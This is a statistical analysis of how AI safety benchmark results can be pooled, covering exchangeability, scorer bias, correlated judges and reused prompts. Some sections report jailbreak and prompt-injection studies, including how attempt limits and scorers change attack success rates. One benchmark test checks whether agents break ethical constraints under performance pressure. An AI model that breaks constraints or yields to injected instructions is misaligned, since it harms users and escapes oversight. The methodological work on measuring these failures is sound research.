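The random-effects analysis also weakens findings of harm. The next table compares the published result for each scaffold with a t interval for μ based on that scaffold's four contrasts.

| Scaffold | Published average over the fixed mix | Plain average of four contrasts, with t interval for μ |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | −1.1 (−5.5 to 3.3) |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | −0.5 (−8.6 to 7.6) |
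| Map-reduce | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | −5.2 (−23.1 to 12.7) |

For map-reduce, the contrasts were −19.4 on TruthfulQA, −8.3 on BBQ, +0.2 on sycophancy and +6.7 on XSTest/OR-Bench. Map-reduce clearly did harm on this mix of benchmarks, but the interval for benchmarks in general includes a large improvement. It also includes zero under the half-normal(2) and half-normal(5) priors.

The wide interval for μ should not reassure anyone who plans to use map-reduce. It means only that these four results cannot determine whether the average effect over other benchmarks is positive or negative. The 19-point loss on TruthfulQA is a real result with a small standard error, whatever that average may be.

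### Inside a single model

All the contrasts so far are averages over six models, or five for sycophancy, but a release decision usually concerns one model. With the multi-agent scaffold, the change over the whole mix ranged from −3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 to +3.8 for Llama 4. Three of the six models had estimates outside the ±2 margin, even though the average over models satisfied it.

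A single model's average across benchmarks can hide just as much. DeepSeek's average score rose by only 0.6 points with the multi-agent scaffold, but its score fell by 9.6 points on BBQ and rose by 9.7 on TruthfulQA. Averaging over models can also hide opposite effects on one benchmark. Under map-reduce, resistance to sycophancy fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4, while the pooled change over five models was an increase of only 0.4.

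Opus 4.6 under map-reduce is a useful test of the random-effects model within one family, because its contrasts are all negative. Gringras reports −16.8 for sycophancy and −24.7 for TruthfulQA. Subtraction from the totals for Opus gives about −3 for BBQ and about −19 for XSTest/OR-Bench, whereas the average across all six models on XSTest/OR-Bench is a gain of 6.7 points.

The four contrasts for Opus average about −16 points, with a standard deviation of 9. They disagree more than those in the multi-agent example, but here the average is far from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about −24 to −8 under a half-normal(5) prior and from −30 to −1 with the t method. Only the improper uniform prior gives an interval that includes zero, from about −40 to +8. An evaluator could therefore claim with some confidence that this scaffold lowers Opus's scores on benchmarks of this kind, although the size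 of the loss is very uncertain.

Opus's lower score under map-reduce doesn't by itself show that the model becomes less safe. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the sub-questions rarely received the answer options. Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items with the options restored. On these items, Opus gave 189 safe answers in direct use, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Most of the loss on those items may therefore come from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions.

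### Where the variation comes from

Gringras also divided the variance of the 60,112 responses, each coded as safe or unsafe, among the factors in the design.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because some combinations are missing. An interaction term such as "scaffold × benchmark" measures how much a scaffold's effect differs between benchmarks. The large residual is expected, since individual yes-or-no outcomes vary a lot even when the model, scaffold and benchmark stay the same.

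The benchmark accounts for about 33 times as much variance as the scaffold, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between benchmarks and 3 between scaffolds. Variance between benchmarks contributes to τ for absolute rates but cancels out in a comparison of two scaffolds.

For scaffolds, however, the contrast still varies across benchmarks after the benchmark effect cancels. The scaffold × benchmark interaction explains about three times as much variance as the scaffold's average effect, partly because the interaction has nine degrees of freedom and the average effect has only three. Per degree of freedom, the two are about equal. A scaffold's effect still varies across these benchmarks by about as much as the scaffolds differ on average, so its pooled effect is of little use for predicting its effect on a new benchmark.

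### A reliability of 0.25, or anything from 0 to 0.88

The study also estimates how well a composite safety score ranks models. It uses generalizability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes as asking how far scores from one set of conditions carry over to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. Here the conditions are the benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient is

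G = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_δ²)

where σ_p² is the variance of the models' lasting differences in safety and σ_δ² is the error variance that can change their order. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses the same coefficient for ranking models by their average over six benchmarks. It counts every interaction with the benchmarks as error, because such interactions make a model's rank change from one benchmark to another. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking holds for any comparable benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 would mean that it carries no information about them.

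Gringras estimates the coefficient at 0.251. The variance σ_p² is about 0.00069, so the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Together, these values imply an error standard deviation of about 4.5 points. When one model's composite score is a few points higher than another's, the gap is more likely to come from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds than from a lasting difference in safety.

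The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be almost useless or very good for ranking models. Gringras resampled the five models that had complete data, and five models on four benchmarks are too few to tell which is true. The interval therefore doesn't prove that composite scores are unreliable. In 18% of the resamples, the coefficient was above 0.70.

Small changes to the data also move the estimate considerably. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, falls to 0.00 if the excluded responses are put back, and is 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing results. The interval for each of these estimates starts at zero. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51, and concludes that a single composite score is not a defensible basis for a release decision.

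The coefficient also concerns only the order of the models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* distinguishes this relative error from absolute error, which includes anything that shifts all scores up or down together. Absolute error matters for a policy that compares a model with a fixed limit, and it includes differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A composite score would therefore be less reliable for checking a limit than for ranking models.

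## Which known differences between benchmarks break exchangeability?

The random-effects analysis of the scaffolding study treated BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy items and XSTest/OR-Bench as four members of one population. This assumes exchangeability, the judgement that relabelling the benchmarks would not change the analyst's expectations. Some of what evaluators know about the benchmarks before seeing any results is incompatible with that judgement.

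### A judgement about labels

Higgins and colleagues define exchangeability formally. The true results θ_1, …, θ_k are exchangeable if their joint prior distribution is the same for every permutation π of the subscripts:

p(θ_1, …, θ_k) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(k))

The true results of exchangeable benchmarks may differ by any amount, provided the analyst cannot say beforehand which will be higher. Each of k exchangeable benchmarks therefore has the same probability, 1/k, of having the highest true result. An analyst who gives one of five benchmarks more than a 20% chance of having the highest true result does not regard them as exchangeable.

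A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement to the random-effects model. If the order of the benchmarks carries no information, then all that matters in a very long list of true results is which values occur and how often. Given that collection of values, the individual results are like draws from it in random order. In a very long list, removing a few values hardly changes the rest, so the draws are practically independent. The analyst does not know the collection, but can describe it with parameters φ that have their own prior:

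p(θ_1, …, θ_k) = ∫ f(θ_1 | φ) · … · f(θ_k | φ) · p(φ) dφ

Every θ_i has the same distribution f, and the results are independent given φ. If f is normal and φ consists of μ and τ, this is the lower line of the random-effects model together with its priors. The theorem is exact if the analyst would extend the judgement of exchangeability to any number of further benchmarks. It does not imply that f is normal, and Higgins and colleagues treat normality as a further judgement by the analyst.

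### No random sample needed

Exchangeability describes the analyst's knowledge, not how the studies came about, so it doesn't require that the safety benchmarks were drawn at random from a population. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about medical studies. They call it a common misinterpretation that a random-effects model assumes the studies themselves were randomly sampled, which would be implausible because researchers design each study in the light of earlier ones. They consider the lack of any need for a sampling mechanism a substantial philosophical advantage of the Bayesian approach.

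The defence fails if the analyst knows enough to expect different results from particular benchmarks. The course notes *Modelos Jerarquicos* illustrate this with divorce rates in eight US states. Without the states' names, an analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in any particular row of the table. But if one row is labelled Nevada, where divorce was known to be unusually common, the analyst should expect a higher rate there before seeing any data. An analyst who knew only that Nevada was one of the eight could still treat the rows as exchangeable, but a safety evaluator always knows which benchmark is which.

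Higgins and colleagues consider exchangeability inappropriate when the analyst believes that particular known features of the studies (covariates) are important. The results may still be partially exchangeable, meaning exchangeable after the analyst accounts for those features.

Higgins and colleagues also warn about bias. Suppose each θ_i is the sum of an unbiased effect and a bias from how researchers ran the study. The usual model assumes that the biases have the same distribution in every study. The pooled mean μ then includes the average bias, and τ² includes the variance of the biases. Higgins and colleagues quote a warning that assuming systematic errors are independent and average out to zero "deserves extreme caution."

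An evaluator cannot tell from the results whether the benchmarks are exchangeable. Rates of 10%, 20% and 30% could come from exchangeable benchmarks or from benchmarks whose order by rate was predictable beforehand. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* likewise describes exchangeability across trials as unverifiable. The evaluator therefore has to defend the assumption with what is known about the benchmarks.

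That defence is harder to make for absolute rates. Tu, Farina and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* that standard meta-analysis treats contrasts between two treatments as exchangeable, but usually not the outcomes under each treatment. Patients, equipment and skill differ from trial to trial, so in their view an average of absolute outcomes has no clear interpretation.

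### Scorers and prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much results depend on the scorer and on the prompts. They chose five benchmarks that appear to measure the same thing, because all five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each of 13 open-source models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. The models included standard chat models, versions adapted to fields such as finance, and "abliterated" versions modified to stop them refusing.

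| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Average score on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | a specific and convincing answer without refusal | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| HEx-PHI | a high degree of compliance that violates policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1–5 | 0.29 |
| HarmEval | anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
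| ForbiddenQuestions | any answer to the question | 0.97 | 0.97 |

An evaluator who had read only the scorers' definitions would correctly expect the highest rate from ForbiddenQuestions and one of the lowest from JailbreakBench. The five benchmarks are therefore not exchangeable for anyone who has read their documentation.

The differences are large on the log-odds scale. If we treat the four scores between 0 and 1 in the third column as rates, their standard deviation is 2.3. The rates in the last column have a standard deviation of 2.1, even though they all describe the same answers to the same prompts. Most of that spread comes from the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which labels nearly everything unsafe. Without it, the standard deviation is still 0.77, which is larger than the median τ under a half-normal(1) prior.

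Across the whole experiment, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same, compared with 0.099 when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the judge model from that of its rubric or threshold. Exchangeability does not depend on which effect is larger, since an evaluator can examine both the scorer and the prompts in advance.

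The choice of prompts can make a high attack success rate just as predictable. Chouldechova and colleagues read a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many were harmless, such as a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly called for an answer that would violate the provider's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A well-behaved model should answer harmless prompts, so a scorer that counts answers as successful attacks will report a high rate.

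### What the benchmarks measure

Exchangeability also restricts how benchmark results vary together across models. If an evaluator treats the model under test as another draw from the population of models already tested, the correlations between benchmarks across those models describe what the evaluator expects for the new one. If the benchmarks are exchangeable, every pair must have the same correlation, because relabelling the benchmarks can turn any pair into any other without changing the evaluator's expectations.

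The correlations are far from equal in the data of Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from up to 192 models to about 5,000 items in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, developed for human examinations, gives each test-taker an ability t and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. The probability of a safe answer is then

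1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this statistical model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for the correlations between these estimates, to the 134 AI models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between AI models and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

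The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark measure strictness, and OR-Bench-Hard measures it in the opposite direction. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form the truthfulness factor, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC form the contextual-harm factor. Strictness correlates at 0.01 with truthfulness and at 0.65 with contextual harm. Within the strictness factor, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89.

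An average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and TruthfulQA would thus count nearly the same behaviour twice, and it would give a misleading prediction for a further benchmark. If that benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests, the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench results would be highly informative and the TruthfulQA result barely informative. The random-effects model nevertheless gives all three equal influence if their standard errors are equal.

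A benchmark's group is not always clear from its description. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the strictness factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight scored by string matching, which may explain part of their resemblance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three, and that the factor names summarise patterns without validating them. Of the 192 models, 36 come from Alibaba, and the correlations within a single model family could differ. But the correlations are unequal whether there are two factors or three.

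Khan and Hadfield-Menell found similar differences between categories of harm. For each category, they measured how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models, and how well that ranking agreed with the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark. If a category such as privacy means the same thing in every benchmark, agreement between benchmarks should be higher than agreement between categories.

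| Category | Rank correlation, same category in different benchmarks | Rank correlation, different categories in the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories passed this test, all by small margins. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the analysis as exploratory because they matched categories by name, and categories with the same name may contain different prompts. An evaluator who wants to pool three privacy scores faces the same problem. The table also shows that privacy results resemble other results from the same benchmark more than they resemble privacy results from other benchmarks. This supports the earlier warning against treating one benchmark's categories as separate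 benchmarks.

Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, may have even less in common. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four of these tests. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether pressure to reach a performance target leads the agent to break ethical or legal constraints. The table shows the rates of unsafe behaviour for four of the models.

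| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the lowest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random ones. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

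This provides no evidence that the four benchmarks agree, but it does not show that they are unrelated. InjecAgent gave a rate of zero for ten of the eleven models, so it could hardly rank them, and AgentHarm used only 50 tasks per model.

The difference in level between AgentDojo and InjecAgent breaks exchangeability. Both test prompt injection, but the AgentDojo rate was higher for all twelve models, so anyone who has seen those results will expect it to be higher for a thirteenth. Inconsistent rankings do not by themselves break exchangeability, because exchangeable benchmarks with a large τ would also rank models inconsistently. They mean, though, that a model's pooled mean μ would hardly help predict how it compares with other models on a further benchmark.

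An evaluator can use other models' results on the same benchmarks to learn how the benchmarks differ. In Gringras's scaffolding data, the benchmark explained about eight times as much variance as the interaction between model and benchmark. So almost nine-tenths of the variance between benchmarks in one model's absolute results came from differences in level that other models' results could have revealed.

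### Attempts and aggregation

Red-team studies also differ in the number of attempts the tester allows. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that the published rates measure those quantities accurately.

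Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define the quantity they measure by specifying what counts as success, which distribution the harmful goals come from, what the attacker may do, and how several attempts at one goal are combined. Comparing a success rate from one attempt per goal with a rate from hundreds is, in their analogy, like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Pooling such rates has the same problem, because their average is not a survival rate over any stated period.

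If a goal counts as reached when any attempt succeeds, allowing more attempts can raise the success rate but never lower it. An evaluator who knows the attempt limits therefore knows the direction of any effect in advance.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the size of the effect by sending Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three scorers recorded a success. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 50% when scored by a language-model judge and 100% when scored by a rule that searches for refusal phrases.

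An evaluator usually cannot convert a published success rate from one attempt limit to another. In an experiment with 100 prompts on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings of the model's randomness. The rate for at least one success in 49 answers rose with randomness, because more prompts acquired a small chance of success. So two studies with the same single-attempt rate can have very different rates over many attempts. Converting between limits would require results for each prompt and attempt, which few studies publish.

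Changes in procedure can also reverse which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that rewrites the request and another, DeepInception, that wraps it in a story. They first allowed the rewriting attack up to 25 answers per goal and DeepInception only one. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of goals and DeepInception on 32%. When both had at most five answers per goal, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

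The scorer had an even larger effect. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data ranked first of eight under the refusal-phrase rule, with a 96% success rate, and last under the language-model judge, with 3%. Many of the answers that the rule counted as successes only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues tested only three small models on 50 requests and claim no statistical significance, but these gaps are too wide to be due to chance, even with only 50 requests.

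Even for one attack on one model, the success rate depends on how the results are summarized. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR attack on Mistral-7B with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of 100 prompts, and the average was 40%. For 88% of the prompts, at least one configuration succeeded.

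Suppose three red-team reports each gave a different one of these figures as "the attack success rate". An evaluator who pooled them would find a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log-odds scale, which would suggest that the true rates differ widely, even though the figures all describe the same attack on the same model with the same prompts. Their order follows from their definitions. The best configuration cannot score below the average, and the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeds cannot be below the best configuration's share.

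### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

An over-refusal benchmark tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, while a harmful-compliance benchmark tests whether it refuses dangerous ones. An evaluator might pool the failure rates from both, but a model that becomes more willing to refuse will tend to do better on the harmful-compliance benchmark and worse on the over-refusal benchmark.

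Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this trade-off across their 134 models. They scored every benchmark so that higher values meant better performance. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests.

The random-effects model cannot represent a negative correlation. Before the analyst sees any results, the covariance between two benchmarks' true results is

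Cov(θ_i, θ_j) = Var(μ)

because the benchmarks share μ and nothing else. A variance is never negative, so a good result on one benchmark can only raise the model's expectation for the others. An evaluator who learns that a model refuses nearly every request in HarmBench should instead expect a worse result on OR-Bench-Hard.

The pooled mean also loses its meaning. Suppose a strict model complies with 5% of harmful requests and refuses 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient model complies with 40% and refuses 5%. Averaging the log-odds gives both models a pooled failure rate of 16%, although a hospital worried about unhelpful refusals would choose the lenient model and a laboratory worried about dangerous instructions would choose the strict one.

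Reversing the sign of one benchmark makes the correlation positive but doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator would then be pooling the model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its refusal rate on harmless ones. The result measures how often the model refuses, and a high value is neither good nor bad.

With more benchmarks, the balance between the two types determines the result. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues test refusal of harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal alone. The researchers point out that a model could raise its average score on such a suite by refusing more requests of every kind.

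Comparing two versions of a model may cancel differences in difficulty between benchmarks, but it does not remove this problem. If the new version is stricter, its rate of harmful compliance should fall and its rate of over-refusal should rise, so the evaluator can predict opposite signs before running either benchmark. The critic in Gringras's multi-agent scaffold had a similar effect on the two kinds of question within BBQ.

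### Differences that τ can absorb

A known difference between benchmarks breaks exchangeability only if it changes what the evaluator expects. If any known difference were enough, no set of benchmarks or medical trials would ever be exchangeable, since all of them differ in known ways.

Suppose two teams independently write 200 requests each for help with fraud, and both use the same scorer and allow one attempt per request. The wording and examples differ, and the true rates might be 10% and 25%. Without further information, nobody could predict which benchmark would have the higher rate. The model is meant for such differences, and τ measures their size. A difference in the number of requests doesn't break exchangeability either, because the standard error σ accounts for it.

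If one team used the ForbiddenQuestions scorer and the other used the JailbreakBench scorer, the evaluator could predict which rate would be higher. The evaluator could also predict this if only one team allowed 100 attempts.

Exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows, so an evaluator who has not read the scoring rules could sincerely regard the two benchmarks as exchangeable. This is a weak defence for a published safety report, because its readers may know the rules, and the pooled result would then rest on an assumption they know to be false. A developer could also get a convenient average by not reading the rules. The judgement of exchangeability should therefore take account of what an informed reader could learn from the benchmarks' documentation and published results.

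### Why a wider prior does not help

An evaluator who suspects that the benchmarks differ in predictable ways might choose a wider prior for τ as a precaution. This would widen the intervals, but the model would still have no information about which benchmarks should score higher.

Suppose a model has unsafe rates of 10% and 14% on two benchmarks with strict scorers, and 45% and 55% on two with lenient scorers. All four have so many items that sampling noise is negligible. The evaluator wants to know whether the rate on another benchmark will exceed 25%. The table compares the answers for given values of τ, without prior information about μ. Each of the last two rows pools only benchmarks with the same type of scorer.

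| Assumption | Central estimate for the next benchmark | Probability that its true rate exceeds 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One population, τ = 1.2 | 27% | 53% |
| One population, τ = 2.4 | 27% | 51% |
| Strict scorer, τ = 0.3 within the group | 12% | about 1% |
| Lenient scorer, τ = 0.3 within the group | 50% | above 99% |

A τ of 1.2 matches the observed spread of the four results. Doubling it widens the 95% prediction interval from 3–84% to 0.2–99%, but hardly changes the probability. That probability is wrong for both types of benchmark, and the evaluator will know which type the next one is. The within-group τ of 0.3 is an assumption, and two benchmarks per group could barely test it. But with a within-group τ of 0.6, the probabilities for the two groups would still be far apart, at about 11% and 93%.

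The pooled mean also depends on how many benchmarks of each type are in the set. If the evaluator added another two strict benchmarks with rates of 12%, the central estimate would fall from 27% to 21%, even though the model would be no safer. A larger τ does not weaken this dependence, because it moves the estimate towards the unweighted average of the included benchmarks.

Every prior on τ, however wide, gives each θ_i the same distribution, symmetric about μ. A wider prior therefore expresses more doubt about how far the results will lie from μ, but still treats each benchmark as equally likely to lie above or below it. An evaluator who knows that a lenient scorer or a larger attempt limit will raise the rate on a particular benchmark knows something about the expected value of its θ_i. To use that knowledge, the evaluator has to give the benchmarks different expected values or keep them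 in separate groups.

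## What if benchmarks share prompts or judges, or were selected?

Grouping benchmarks by scorer accounts for differences that an evaluator can predict. The random-effects model also assumes that the results are independent given μ and τ, and that nobody selected them for what they show. When either assumption fails, a pooled result can look more certain than it is, often because the results agree more closely than independent, unselected results would.

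### The effective number of benchmarks

Suppose that each of k results has variance σ² + τ² around μ, and that any two have correlation ρ because something pushes them in the same direction. The variance of their average is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by k². There are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ(σ² + τ²), so

Var(ȳ) = (σ² + τ²)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

If the results were independent, their mean would have variance (σ² + τ²)/k. The effective number of benchmarks is therefore k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), the number of independent benchmarks that would give as much information about μ as the k correlated ones.

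| Correlation ρ | 3 benchmarks | 5 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7, and at that correlation even a hundred would count as fewer than two.

Correlation also makes the results look more alike, because an error that shifts all of them equally leaves the differences between them unchanged. Their sample variance is on average only (1 − ρ)(σ² + τ²), so an analyst who assumes independence underestimates the variance of the average by a factor of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 6 for five benchmarks with ρ = 0.5. In that case, with equal standard errors, a 95% Hartung–Knapp interval would contain μ only 68% of the time. The analyst cannot detect the problem from the results,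 because a small scatter may mean either that the benchmarks differ little or that they share an error.

Research on judge models has measured ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

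Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten smaller judges with correlated votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, against 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

These correlations describe errors on single items, so they do not give the value of ρ for whole benchmarks. An evaluator who wants that value has to reason about what the benchmarks share.

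### One judge for every benchmark

A common judge is probably the most serious of these links. Recall that the expected rate a judge reports is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where α is the true rate of unsafe answers and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Writing FNR for the share of unsafe answers it misses, 1 − TPR, the same formula becomes

E(rate) = α + (FPR + FNR)(α* − α), with α* = FPR/(FPR + FNR)

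The judge therefore moves every benchmark's rate the same fraction of the way towards a fixed value, α*. It overestimates rates below α* and underestimates rates above it, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also describes.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides realistic error rates by comparing six scorers with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers. The next table applies the error rates of three of those scorers to three invented benchmarks with true unsafe rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. The pooled rate is the average of the benchmarks' log-odds, converted back to a rate.

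| Judge | FPR | TPR | Expected reported rates | Pooled rate | Standard deviation of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 2%, 5%, 10% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 94.5% | 13%, 16%, 20% | 16% | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 39.1% | 10%, 11%, 12% | 11% | 0.13 |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 87.3% | 28%, 30%, 33% | 30% | 0.12 |

With the HarmBench classifier, the pooled rate is six times the true value of 5%, and most of the real variation between the benchmarks disappears. If each benchmark has 200 prompts and yields its expected result, the results differ by less than sampling noise alone would predict. A half-normal(0.5) prior on τ then gives a 95% interval for the pooled rate of about 23–38%. Even the improper uniform prior, the widest used so far, gives about 12–58%, which excludes the true value.

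Changing the prior on τ would not reveal the error. To a first approximation, the judge adds the same shift b to every result, so y_i = θ_i + b + noise. The likelihood of τ depends only on the differences between the results, and b cancels out of those. The analysis therefore estimates μ + b and cannot separate μ from b. Its interval may be good for the rate this judge would report on similar benchmarks, but readers of a safety report will take it as an interval for the rate of harmful behaviour.

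### Can the evaluator correct for the judge?

If TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

α = (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, applies this adjustment because its judge flags too many violations. It reports the unadjusted figures as the main result and the adjusted ones as a sensitivity analysis.

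That caution is justified, because the error rates are estimates. The percentages that Chao and colleagues report correspond to 190 harmless answers, so the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. In the invented example, the correction recovers the true average of about 6%, but the uncertainty in that one error rate makes the 95% interval run from 0% to about 15%. Labelling more answers by hand would narrow the interval, but adding benchmarks would not, because they would all use the same correction.

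The correction also requires error rates that hold for the model under test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's answers could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. If one model family writes in such a style, a true unsafe rate of 50% would appear 12 points lower on every benchmark that uses the judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found model-dependent biases of up to 24%, even among four models derived from the same original.

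Using a different judge for each benchmark helps only partly, because judges tend to make the same errors. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.60 among three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, for several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The humans labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study does not give error rates for ordinary answers, but it does show that agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

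### Reused prompts

Safety benchmarks also reuse one another's prompts. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a related competition. If two benchmarks with n₁ and n₂ prompts share m of them, and the model behaves the same way both times on a shared prompt, their sampling errors have a correlation of about m/√(n₁n₂). HarmBench has 400 test prompts, so the correlation between its sampling error and JailbreakBench's is at most 27/200, or 0.14. The correlation between their results is smaller. If σ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, it is about 0.02, which is negligible.

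Red-team studies that draw on the same public prompt set are a greater concern. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested only 40 to 159 prompts from existing datasets, and note that the selection is often poorly documented. Two such studies of the same model may have used nearly the same prompts. If so, the second is closer to a repeat run than to another benchmark.

A text comparison can find copied prompts. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared the overlapping eight-character strings in its prompts. It counted its 200 harm-related questions as 162 because many were near-duplicates. None of the 200 closely matched any of the 298 prompts in another part of the suite. This check misses prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. For example, 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty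 Jailbreaks* (2024).

### A model for similar prompts

The Bayesian model that Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues propose in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* addresses that kind of repetition within a single benchmark. A language model first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups the prompts into S clusters. The number of clusters is unknown, with a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts. All prompts in cluster c share one success probability p_c, which has a uniform prior, and if the tester runs each prompt m times, the number of successes on prompt i is

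x_i ~ Binomial(m, p_c)

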